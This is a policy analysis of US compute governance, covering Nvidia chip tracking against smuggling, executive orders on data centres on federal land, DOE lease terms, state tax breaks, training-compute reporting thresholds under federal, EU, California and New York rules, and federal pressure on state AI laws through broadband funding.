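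On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (smaller companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia will also keep sending staff to check that chips are still where it shipped them. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports a claim that cloud companies there must join the monitoring programme to become official partners. The requirement has no start date yet. A company that wants to remain a partner will probably comply, but a shell company that plans to vanish within months has little reason to, unless Nvidia checks before it ships.

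### The industry's objections and the replies

Chipmakers have said since 2025 that the tracking technology is not ready. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and other trade groups asked the House committee for a full review of feasibility and standards before any legislation. In March 2026 the association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The CAIS Action Fund responds that the groups want proof from worldwide use but oppose the deployment that would provide it.

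Nvidia's own statements, as Foster reports them, have undercut this objection. Foster, a Democrat who helped introduce the House bill, is a former particle physicist who has designed computer chips. In 2025 he told Reuters that much of the necessary technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts agreed. In November 2026 he told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said much the same. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", but said "they never put anything in writing". Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked about it.

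Foster's account comes from one supporter of the bill, so it should not carry much weight alone, but it fits Nvidia's public conduct. The CAIS Action Fund quotes the company as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop", and less than three weeks after the interview Nvidia announced that it would require such checks from some of its customers. The remaining technical doubt is whether the checks can withstand determined smugglers, which is a good reason to test them against skilled attackers before relying on them.

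Nvidia also objects on security grounds, saying that its chips should have "no backdoors, no kill switches, no spyware" and that hackers can attack any chip its makers can control remotely. Supporters reply that a location check only reads a signature and a clock. It cannot stop a chip or see what the chip is computing, and it relies on identity functions that Nvidia already sells to cloud companies. The CAIS Action Fund also rejects the comparison with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device whose built-in keys let the American government read messages. Nvidia's warning applies better to a stricter bill that Foster plans for next year. Under that bill, advanced GPUs would need a valid licence before they could connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Depending on its design, such a check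 could give a government the remote off-switch that the current bill avoids.

The industry's best argument is that tracking could push buyers towards Huawei. Transformer suggests that the bill helped prompt Chinese officials to question Nvidia about security in 2025. But the bill is meant to keep chips out of China anyway, so Chinese suspicion matters less than the reaction of buyers in the Gulf or South-East Asia, who can legally buy American chips and may not want an American company to know where their machines are.

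Supporters answer that the alternative to tracking is a broader ban. If officials cannot tell an honest Malaysian buyer from a smuggler, they will restrict sales to both. The new November rules lend some support to this argument. They require a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers unusually likely to be used for diversion. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that the rules were "another hurdle" for honest customers. But he said his company would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped those customers get approval.

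Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace made a more basic objection in 2025, when the administration was relaxing its controls. He said tracking makes sense only if Washington still wants to restrict China's access to chips. The administration's later approval of H200 sales partly supported his objection. The objection is weaker as of December 2026, because Nvidia no longer ships H200s to China and Congress is close to banning sales of Blackwell chips there. A ban would also make tracking more necessary, because each restriction raises the price that Chinese buyers will pay smugglers.

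### Tracking and chip subsidies

The bill's sponsors presented it as help for American industry. The U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025), as introduced, says that better detection would allow looser export controls and larger, faster shipments to partner countries. If that happened, tracking and subsidies would both help raise sales of American chips. The committee text that Rehman quotes does not require Commerce to loosen any control in return, so the benefit depends on later decisions.

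Nobody has published a good estimate of what tracking would cost chipmakers in lost sales. It might push some honest buyers to a rival, but Huawei cannot yet supply many of them, and while advanced chips are scarce, chipmakers can usually sell to someone else. The loss could grow once supply catches up with demand. Tracking would also cost chipmakers the sales that now go to smugglers. David Sacks has said that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because "it's profitable". In this case the Treasury has a financial interest in enforcement, because smuggled chips bring in no tariff revenue.

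Factories in the United States do little to help the government require chip tracking. The duty applies at export, so a chip that Nvidia made in Taiwan and sold to Malaysia would need the same check as one made in Arizona. The designer, not the foundry, decides which security functions go into a chip and writes the software that uses them, and Washington has authority over Nvidia and AMD wherever their chips are made. Domestic plants might help later if Commerce required tamper-resistant hardware, because inspectors could visit an American packaging plant more easily than one in Taiwan. Support for chipmakers in other countries makes tracking harder to require, since Huawei will not add a location check to comply with an American law.

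Public research money has contributed little to chip tracking. Commerce's closest research award, to OBSIDIA, is for detecting counterfeits, not for locating chips. Nvidia developed Fleet Intelligence itself, and signal-based location checks are cheap enough not to need a subsidy. Tamper-resistant hardware is a better use for public money because it takes years to design and few buyers will pay extra for a chip that is harder for them to tamper with. The first company to build it would bear the cost while its competitors waited for a rule that, under the committee's version of the bill, might not come until 2030.

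## Federal land and permits for data centres

The Chip Security Act would apply only to chips that leave the United States. Chips in American data centres are already subject to American law, and some of those data centres may soon be built on federal land. In January 2025 President Biden offered developers such land on conditions that included security standards and risk evaluations of the AI models on site. Six months later President Trump revoked the conditions but continued to offer the land.

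### Lease terms under Order 14141

Biden signed Executive Order 14141 six days before he left office. It directed the Defense and Energy departments each to find at least three sites, if possible, that companies could lease for "frontier" AI data centres. A data centre counted as frontier if a developer could use it to produce, within a reasonable time, a model that roughly matched the state of the art in performance or in the compute used to develop it. Unlike a fixed FLOP threshold, this definition does not need updating as models grow.

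*Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025) set a fast schedule. The departments were to invite proposals by the end of March 2025 and choose winners by the end of June, and the data centres were to reach full capacity by the end of 2027. Applicants had to describe the frontier training they planned to do on the site and how they would secure it.

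The departments then had to put certain terms into the leases, as far as their legal powers and the public interest allowed. Lessees would follow technical standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security, which covered model weights as well as buildings and machines. NIST and its AI Safety Institute would choose the standards, and the institute would write security guidelines for frontier training. The Defense Department had a year to write stricter rules, with penalties, for protecting computing hardware on its sites, and the Energy Department had to impose essentially the same rules on its sites.

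Companies that owned or ran a frontier data centre on federal land also had to sign a memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute, so that the two could evaluate models together for national-security and other significant risks. The memorandum covered any model developed, modified, run or stored on the site, so a model trained in a private data centre in Texas would have been covered once its owner ran it on federal land. But the order set no standard that a model had to meet, and it neither required developers to hold back a model that did badly nor gave the institute the power to stop one.

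Lessees had to report who had invested in the site and in the models running there, and to limit the involvement of anyone the government considered a security risk. They also had to offer those models to the government for national-security work at or below market rates, and to plan how start-ups could rent any spare compute.

The order also required lessees to secure enough new clean power to cover the data centre's planned needs, matched to its use hour by hour. They had to pay all related costs, including a market rent for the land. When choosing winners, the departments were to consider whether applicants would pay prevailing wages, hire apprentices and sign a project labour agreement, which is a union contract that covers a whole building project.

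Developers also had to buy an appropriate share of their most advanced chips from American factories, or make a plan to qualify such chips for use in their data centres. This clause was ordinary industrial policy, since it would have created customers for the factories the CHIPS Act subsidised.

The evaluation clause would have required little more of OpenAI and Anthropic, which had already signed evaluation agreements with the AI Safety Institute in August 2024 without getting any land in return. Supplying a huge data centre with new clean power in every hour of the day by 2027 would have been much harder. A president who thought the package too burdensome could have dropped the power clause and kept the evaluations.

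### What replaced it

Trump signed Executive Order 14318 on 23 July 2025, revoking Biden's order. The new order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), covers "qualifying projects" on federal or private land. A project qualifies if its sponsor commits at least $500 million, it adds more than 100 megawatts of electrical load, it protects national security, or one of four cabinet secretaries designates it.

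The order defines a data-centre project as one that needs more than 100 megawatts for AI, so any project that fits the definition should already meet the 100-megawatt test. The other tests matter mainly for suppliers, because the order also covers factories and other infrastructure that data centres depend on, including chip plants, power lines and gas turbines. None of the tests depends on what the data centre will compute.

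The Commerce Department must set up a financial support programme for these projects, which could include loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy what a project produces. The order provides no new money, and agencies must look for suitable existing funds.

Several of the order's provisions shorten environmental review. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, a federal agency must study the environmental effects of a major action before taking it. Agencies can exclude types of action that normally do little harm from detailed study, and the order directs them to find or create such exclusions for qualifying projects. The Environmental Protection Agency must adjust its rules on air, water and hazardous waste to speed up permits, and wildlife officials must review common construction work for ten years at a time instead of project by project.

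Another provision could discourage agencies from attaching conditions to financial aid. Aid does not trigger an environmental review if the agency lacks substantial control over how the recipient uses it, and the order presumes that the agency lacks such control when the aid covers less than half of a project's cost. An agency that used a grant to influence what a data centre was used for would be exercising that kind of control, and opponents could then argue in court that it should have done a full review.

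| Subject | Order 14141, January 2025 | Order 14318, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | Frontier data centres on federal sites | Data centres above 100 megawatts and their suppliers, on any land |
| Support | Land at market rent, faster permits | Land, faster permits, possible loans, grants and tax incentives |
| Security | Standards for the site, its hardware and model weights | Protection of military sites |
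| Model evaluation | Agreement with the AI Safety Institute | None |
| Electricity | New clean power, matched hourly | Any source, including gas and coal |
| Labour | Factor in choosing winners | None |
| American-made chips | Purchase share or plan | Chip factories can qualify for support |

Both presidents wanted to speed up data centre construction. Biden's order also told agencies to look for exclusions from environmental review, and it aimed to have every construction permit issued by the end of 2025. The two orders differ much more in what they required developers to do for the public in return.

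### From sixteen sites to a few developers

The Energy Department named 16 possible sites in April 2025, while Biden's order was still in force. On 24 July, the day after Trump revoked it, the department picked four of them. All four belong to the country's nuclear programme and have land, roads and, in some cases, strong power connections. The department issued the first solicitation, for Idaho, in September, more than five months after the date Biden had set.

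| Site | Solicitation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho National Laboratory | September 2025 | Department planned to choose by 19 December 2025 |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | September 2025 | Department declined all proposals for now |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | September 2025 | Amentum entered lease talks in July 2026 |
| Paducah, Kentucky | October 2025 | Department chose Brookfield and NextEra in July 2026 |

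In Idaho, the Department of Energy offered developers up to 100,000 acres. According to *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, developers would have to find their own electricity, buy water rights on the open market and arrange network connections. McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues (2025), in *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers*, write that the department would give no direct funding but encouraged applicants to seek federal loans. In its July 2026 announcements of developers, the department named none for Idaho.

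Paducah has the larger of the two projects that the Department of Energy announced for the four sites in July 2026. The investment firm Brookfield will build and run a 1.8-gigawatt campus on a former uranium enrichment site, and the utility company NextEra will supply the power, mostly from gas. The department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) puts the private investment at more than $100 billion and gives 2031 as the expected end of construction. Sastry and colleagues estimate that 20,000 H100s draw about 25 megawatts before cooling. At that rate, the campus could power at most about 1.4 million of them. Newer chips would get more compute from the same electricity.

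The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, chose the engineering company Amentum to negotiate a lease at Savannah River. Amentum plans a one-gigawatt data centre that would run on gas at first and on nuclear power later. World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026) reports that DC BLOX, a data-centre company, will be its partner. The choice is not a final award, and NNSA (2026) says any lease will depend on further negotiation, permits, and safety and security evaluations.

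In August 2026 a spokesman said that the department was turning down the proposals it had received for two tracts at Oak Ridge, for now, to concentrate on Paducah and on Portsmouth, an Ohio site outside the original four. He gave no other reason, according to Pounds in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*. The department was still working to complete and sign the leases for Paducah and Portsmouth. A government has most power to set terms before it signs, so the Paducah lease may have been the best opportunity to restore some of what the 2025 revocation removed.

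### The security terms that survived

The Department of Energy's Oak Ridge solicitation, *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), is the most detailed account of what the department now requires of a lessee, though it has not resulted in a lease. Every applicant must submit a security plan that covers cyber, physical, supply-chain "and other security risks". The department can review security throughout the lease, demand more precautions, and end the lease if a serious risk remains.

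Applicants must be American companies under majority American ownership and control, and they must disclose their foreign connections. Lessees must report any change in those connections within 15 business days. The department screens everyone involved for foreign influence before the award and throughout the lease, and applicants cannot appeal its findings. Lessees need written permission to sublet the property or transfer the lease, which would help keep an unknown company from taking over the site.

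As landlord, the government may enter the property at reasonable times, and at any time in an emergency, for any purpose compatible with the tenant's permitted use. Applicants must also describe who will use the data centre and for what.

These provisions protect the site from spies, thieves and hostile investors. None of them requires a lessee to let anyone test its models. The phrase "other security risks" could cover a model that helps people make weapons, and the department could try to include such risks when it negotiates the final plan. But it has promised to base the plan on existing standards, most of which concern networks and buildings.

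The department also gives security little weight when it chooses a winner. It gives the most weight to the return to the government and the applicant's finances. The project plan, which contains the security plan, is in the least important group of factors. An applicant with an excellent security plan could therefore lose to one that offers more rent. This is a small example of the interest effect, since a department that earns rent from a data centre has a reason to prefer the tenant who pays most.

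Protection for household electricity bills, which voters notice every month, is the condition that has best survived the change of president. Biden's order told the departments to keep data centres from raising other customers' bills. The Trump administration has its own "Ratepayer Protection Pledge", and the Energy Department promises that Paducah will have more generation and storage capacity than the campus needs.

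### Does building at home make oversight easier?

The best safety argument for supporting domestic data centres is that the US government can oversee them. Congress can require the operator of a data centre in Kentucky to keep records, courts can order it to hand them over, and officials can count its chips.

A count of the chips would be useful even to an inspector who could not see what they were doing. Suppose that Paducah held 1.4 million H100s running at 30 per cent of their peak speed. In a month they would perform about 10^27 FLOP, some fifty times the compute that trained GPT-4. If the companies using the campus reported training runs that came to a tenth of that, officials could ask them how the rest of the compute had been used. The companies might well answer that it had served customers, which a regulator could check against their logs and bills.

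However, officials would have no reason to count the chips unless a law or lease required it. Federal reporting duties for large training runs and clusters, covered in the next section, would provide such a reason. Without them, an inspector needs evidence of a specific offence to get a warrant for a private data centre. On federal land, the landlord's right of entry makes access simpler, but it does not specify what to look for or oblige the tenant to explain what the landlord finds.

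It is also unclear how much federal support changes where data centres are built. American cloud companies already own most of the world's AI compute, and many of their largest sites are in the United States. If Brookfield would otherwise have built in Texas, the Paducah lease only moved the campus within the country. In that case the government gained a landlord's rights over the campus but no new jurisdiction. The effect on location is larger when the alternative is abroad, as it may be for a company that could get cheap power and public money in the Gulf.

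Conditions on federal land have a related weakness, because a developer who dislikes them can build on private land. The evaluation agreement in Biden's order would have applied only to companies that wanted federal sites, so a reckless developer could have avoided it by building elsewhere. The terms would have worked best if federal sites offered something that private land could not, such as a faster power connection.

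### The objection from speed

Critics of fast permitting argue that hurrying data centres into operation leaves the government less time to write rules for them. The Department of Energy's schedule for Oak Ridge lends this some support. The department expected development to take six to 18 months and construction one to two years, so a data centre could open between 18 months and three and a half years after the lease. The Chip Security Act, a fairly narrow bill with support from both parties, is still not law after about 19 months in Congress. A broader law on AI risk would probably take longer.

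However, much of the oversight can wait until after construction. A data centre runs for ten years or more, and a reporting law passed in its third year would apply from then on. The Oak Ridge solicitation requires development on the site to follow federal, state and local laws, including later amendments. Congress could therefore impose new duties on existing data centres, as it has imposed new pollution rules on old power stations.

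Some losses from delay would be permanent. Retrofitting a building to resist a well-equipped spy agency is expensive, and modifying the chips inside so that they can prove their identity may be impossible. If a developer trains a dangerous model in the first year and releases its weights, no later inspection can undo the release. Companies that have invested $100 billion will also lobby harder against new rules than companies still choosing a site. The case for acting early is therefore strongest for physical security and evaluation of new models, and weaker for record-keeping.

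Faster environmental review does not itself remove a check on AI, because the reviews cover air, water, wildlife and historic sites, not the models that a data centre would train. Long reviews slowed AI only by delaying construction. Anyone who values that delay has to show that someone would use the extra time to write rules or do safety research, which neither order required.

The federal sites are also taking longer than the policy suggests. Biden wanted them at full capacity by the end of 2027, but construction at Paducah is due to end in 2031. Congress therefore has about five years to put rules in place before that campus is complete. It has much less time for private sites, and Order 14318 speeds up many of those as well.

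### State tax exemptions

More than 30 states exempt data centres from sales tax, which would otherwise apply to servers and the chips in them. This is a simple example of the price effect. At a 6 per cent rate, an exemption saves about $2,000 on a $34,000 H100, and about $200 million on 100,000 of them. The saving recurs because operators replace their chips every few years.

The conditions mostly concern investment and jobs. Under the rules in force in 2024, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, required operators to invest at least $150 million and create 50 jobs that paid one and a half times the local average wage. That is one job for every $3 million. Large AI data centres employ few people for their cost. At Paducah, the Energy Department expects 600 permanent jobs from more than $100 billion, or about one for every $167 million. Such a project can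 easily meet a jobs condition, so the state gets little in return for the tax it gives up.

Some states have asked for more than investment and jobs in return for a tax break. The exemption Illinois created in 2019 required data centres to invest $250 million, create 20 jobs, and either become carbon-neutral or obtain a recognised green-building certificate. A state could also make its exemption depend on a security audit, or on proof that the developers renting the chips had published their safety tests.

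A developer can usually choose among several states with good power connections, so a state that added a costly condition alone would risk losing the project to a neighbour. The exemption also does not bring chips under federal law, since either site would be in the United States. A federal condition would avoid this competition, at least among states, but outside proposals for special data-centre zones with security terms have not yet become law.

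### Local opposition

Towns and counties have been much tougher on data centres than Washington has. On 3 November 2026, voters sided against the industry in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted across ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The news organisation Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

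The opponents' main complaints were utility bills, water use and air pollution. People who live near data centres also complain of noise from the cooling equipment. These are good reasons for a town to refuse a data centre, and they apply whether it is training a dangerous model or storing photographs. A ballot measure that limits a site's water use could block a carefully run AI laboratory but allow a careless one that used dry cooling.

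Around Oak Ridge, Anderson and Roane counties have adopted two-year moratoriums, though Pounds notes that these do not apply within the city. The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, an environmental group, wants an 18-month national moratorium so that governments can first write rules on "transparency, pollution, cost, and risk". Such a pause could also give lawmakers time to consider AI risk, but the campaign against data centres is about their local effects.

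Enough local refusals could still slow AI by making sites scarce, and the effect on safety would depend on where developers went next. If they moved to another American town, the refusals would delay them and raise their costs but change little else. If they moved abroad, the United States would lose the legal authority that the place effect provides.

Developers might also turn to federal land. Local zoning does not bind the tract beside Oak Ridge National Laboratory, though the Energy Department says it would coordinate with the city. As more counties refuse data centres, such sites become more valuable, and the government could ask for more in return for a lease. Voters worried about their water bills could therefore give the government more leverage on AI safety, but only if the Energy Department required model evaluation or stronger security in the leases it is negotiating.

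## Reporting thresholds and state AI laws during the build-out

An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 required companies to report their largest training runs and computing clusters, which gave the federal government a reason to count the chips in private data centres. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The remaining reporting duties come from the European Union, California and soon New York, while the federal government deals with powerful models one at a time.

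### The 2023 order and the BIS reporting rule

Biden's Executive Order 14110 set compute thresholds above which companies had to report to the government. Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP had to tell the Commerce Department about their plans, security and safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological data such as DNA sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Anyone who owned or acquired a cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 FLOP/s had to report its location and total computing power.

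BIS sent companies a mandatory survey in January 2024, and in September it proposed a rule to require regular reports. Under the proposal, published in the Federal Register (2024), a company would email BIS every quarter about any training run or cluster it planned for the next six months that exceeded the thresholds. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The questions would cover who held the model's weights, how the company protected them, and how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to make it misbehave. A company that stopped such work would have to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters.

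The proposal rested on the Defense Production Act, a law meant to secure the supplies that the military needs, so BIS had to justify it as an industry survey. It argued that the reports would help the government decide whether to "stimulate development" of powerful models, and whether the defence industry could safely use them. The same reports could therefore have guided both subsidies and safety oversight. BIS expected all the companies together to spend only about 5,000 hours a year on them, or two and a half full-time jobs.

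BIS never finalized the rule. A later president could revive it under the same Act without a new law, if Congress keeps the Act in force.

### What the thresholds mean in chips and days

The order's two thresholds fit together. A hundred thousand chips that each peak at 10^15 FLOP/s make a cluster of 10^20 FLOP/s. If the cluster reaches a third of its peak during training, the time it needs to cross the model threshold is:

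10^26 ÷ (10^20 × 1/3) = 3 million seconds, or about 35 days

The same cluster would pass the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in three and a half days. If the campus planned for Paducah held 1.4 million H100s running at 30 per cent of peak, it could cross the American threshold in under three days. Quarterly reports on past activity would often arrive long after such a run had finished, so it mattered that BIS also asked about plans.

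Companies would have had some room to argue about what counts, because the proposed rule does not say how many bits each number should have. The cluster threshold could mean about 100,000 H100s at 16 bits or about 50,000 at 8 bits. BIS did specify that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations. It also dropped the order's condition that the machines be in a single data centre, so a company could not have avoided reporting by spreading a cluster across neighbouring buildings.

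A cluster at the old reporting threshold, about 100,000 H100s, would draw about 125 megawatts before cooling, by Sastry and colleagues' power figures. Trump's permitting order offers faster approval to AI data centres above 100 megawatts. The federal government now offers faster approval to projects of roughly the size that once had to report, without asking how much compute they will hold.

### The laws in Europe, California and New York

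| Rule | Threshold | Main duties above it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP for models, 10^20 FLOP/s for clusters | Report plans, security, test results and cluster locations | Revoked in January 2025 |
| BIS reporting rule | The same | Quarterly notices, answers within 30 days | Proposed in 2024, never final |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
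| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish safety documents, report incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Much the same as California's | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model does not pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, and the Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

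SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, relies mostly on disclosure. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting both the original training run and later modifications. These developers must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state their assessments of the risks from models they use internally. The law also protects employees who report dangers and begins planning for a public computing cluster.

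New York's legislature originally passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to replace most of it with text modelled on California's. The New York version requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's, and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

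The penalties in the two state laws are small for companies of this size. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic spent on compute every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. New York can fine a developer up to $3 million for a repeat violation.

All three laws apply to developers. None has a threshold for clusters, so no American or European AI law now requires the owner of a very large cluster to disclose its location. The laws also apply regardless of where the chips are. An American company that sells its model in Europe must send the Commission the same reports whether it trained the model in Ohio or Abu Dhabi. For this kind of oversight, control over access to a large market gives regulators the leverage that the place effect would otherwise provide, so a subsidy that brings a data centre home adds little. A subsidy would add more if the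 government wanted to inspect the chips themselves, but the two state laws do not provide for such inspections.

### How many models and sites cross each line

In September 2024, BIS thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, and that all or virtually all models in use fell below 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI later estimated that training Grok 3, which Elon Musk's xAI released a month after Trump revoked the order, took several times that much. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models, from 12 developers, above the European threshold.

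Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 will have passed 10^26. They expect the number of new models crossing each threshold to rise every year.

Clusters are growing at a similar pace. By Lee's estimates, the largest data centre of 2025 could complete about four runs of 10^26 FLOP a month, and the Microsoft site expected by the end of 2027 could complete 45 a month. The two campuses that the Energy Department announced in July, at Paducah and Savannah River, would be about 14 and 8 times the old cluster threshold if they ran on H100s, and larger with newer chips.

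A government could easily keep a register of clusters of at least 10^20 FLOP/s, because there cannot be very many. Epoch AI put the world's stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026, enough for about 150 clusters of that minimum size. If the stock grew 2.6-fold over the year, the maximum would now be about 400. The real number must be much lower, because the largest sites hold several times the minimum and many chips are in smaller clusters.

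The European threshold has therefore become too broad to identify the frontier, since it covers models at the level of GPT-4, which is almost four years old. The 10^26 threshold still excludes nearly everyone, because a run that size costs about $500 million at the rental price behind the $100 million estimate for repeating GPT-4, though newer chips make it cheaper. But the threshold no longer covers only the leading developers. If the largest runs have kept growing fivefold a year since GPT-4, the biggest of late 2026 would be around 80 times the threshold.

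An overly broad threshold adds little burden when the duty is to send an email or publish a document, and the state laws' revenue test exempts smaller companies from the heavier duties. The burden would be much greater if companies above the threshold had to wait for a licence.

Missing dangerous models is a more serious problem than covering ordinary ones. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* describes compute as "a screen, not a definition of risk", because developers can split their runs to stay under a threshold, and later training can add abilities without using much compute. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given ability over time. A fixed threshold can therefore cover ordinary models while missing dangerous ones. Raising it would exempt ordinary models but miss more of the dangerous ones that need little compute.

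One alternative is a threshold that moves with the frontier. Kumar and Manning found that a rule covering models within a factor of ten of the largest run so far would capture about 14 to 16 new models a year until 2028. Biden's order on federal land similarly defined a frontier data centre by the state of the art. But a developer cannot be sure whether a moving threshold covers it unless it knows how large its rivals' runs are, so somebody has to collect those figures. A moving threshold would therefore work best alongside a fixed reporting duty. For example, a regulator could require reports above 10^26 FLOP and testing only for models near the frontier.

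### Broadband money and state AI laws

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an order to discourage states from regulating AI. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025) says companies must be free to innovate "without cumbersome regulation". It told the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws and the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court.

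The order also told Commerce to make states with onerous AI laws ineligible, as far as federal law allows, for leftover money from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) programme, which Congress had created to bring fast internet to places without it. About half of the programme's $42 billion was left over after states had planned their networks, and they hoped to spend it on other things, such as modern emergency call systems. Other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their own grants, under which a state could keep its AI law if it promised not to enforce the law while receiving the money.

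Here the leverage effect works against oversight. Safety conditions would give companies support in return for accepting more scrutiny, but this condition rewards states for scrutinising companies less. If California kept SB 53, the loss would fall on people with poor internet connections, who have no particular influence over AI policy.

The order names only one state law, Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, but it directs Commerce to list laws that force developers to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are disclosure laws, so they are plausible targets. The federal law that the order tells officials to draft would not override state rules on "AI compute and data center infrastructure", so it might not affect a state that made a data centre's tax exemption depend on a security audit. This protection does not extend to the broadband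 condition or the task force.

The legal basis for the condition is weak. The Institute for Law & AI points out that an executive order cannot override state AI laws. Under the Supreme Court's 1987 decision in *South Dakota v. Dole*, conditions on federal grants to states must be clear and related to the purpose of the spending. Representative Doris Matsui of California told a hearing in June 2026 that Congress "did not condition broadband funding on whether a state regulates AI". To meet this objection, the order directs Commerce to explain how differing state AI laws threaten broadband projects, but a duty to publish safety tests seems unlikely to prevent companies from laying cable.

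The condition has not yet taken effect. Commerce's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which runs the programme, was due to publish it by 11 March 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026) reported a few days earlier that the agency was delaying publication to review comments. NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, said at the June hearing that there was "no final decision" on the AI condition, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026).

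In September, NTIA decided to spend part of the remaining $21 billion on homes and businesses that still lacked service. It said it would decide on other uses once it knew what this would cost (Broadband Breakfast, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, 2026). That process could take up to 277 days, which would put the guidance on those other uses in June 2027. The new round could also cost $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion, so there will be less money left to withhold. At the end of September, six senators from both parties were still asking for the guidance (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026).

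The delay has hurt every state, including those with no AI laws, so it has hardly been a targeted penalty. The threat has not stopped states from legislating either. Hochul signed the RAISE Act within ten days of the order. Six months later, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) found that states were regulating AI more, though with narrower laws than before. In December 2026, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) reported that an industry association still saw interest from both parties. Federal pressure may partly explain the narrower laws, but governors had already rejected several broad bills as too hard on the industry.

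California's response to another federal condition suggests how a state might react if NTIA ever imposed the AI condition. In November the state accepted $1.4 billion for building networks, although consumer advocates feared that federal conditions would effectively nullify its net neutrality law, which requires internet providers to treat all traffic alike. *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the state said it still wanted to enforce the law. California's original BEAD share was about $1.86 billion, so the AI condition could put at most the remaining $460 million or so at risk, in a state with a yearly budget of more than $300 billion.

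The court challenges have gone further. The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against the Colorado law, as Pillsbury (2026) notes.

### Voluntary review and the June withdrawal

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. On 2 June Trump signed an order that asks developers of "covered frontier models" to give the government access for up to 30 days before release (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The order disclaims any licensing requirement. According to the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, officials are to set the threshold for covered models through classified tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, rather than by compute.

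Ten days later, before anyone had written the framework, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to give any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, including foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it would have to turn the models off for all customers to comply. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

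The letter stretched the export rules. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that BIS can privately notify a company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. BIS cited a rule on military intelligence in a few countries, including China and Russia, but applied the restriction to foreigners of every nationality. The export rules treat releasing technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. But someone who sends a model a question never sees its weights or source code, and BIS had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

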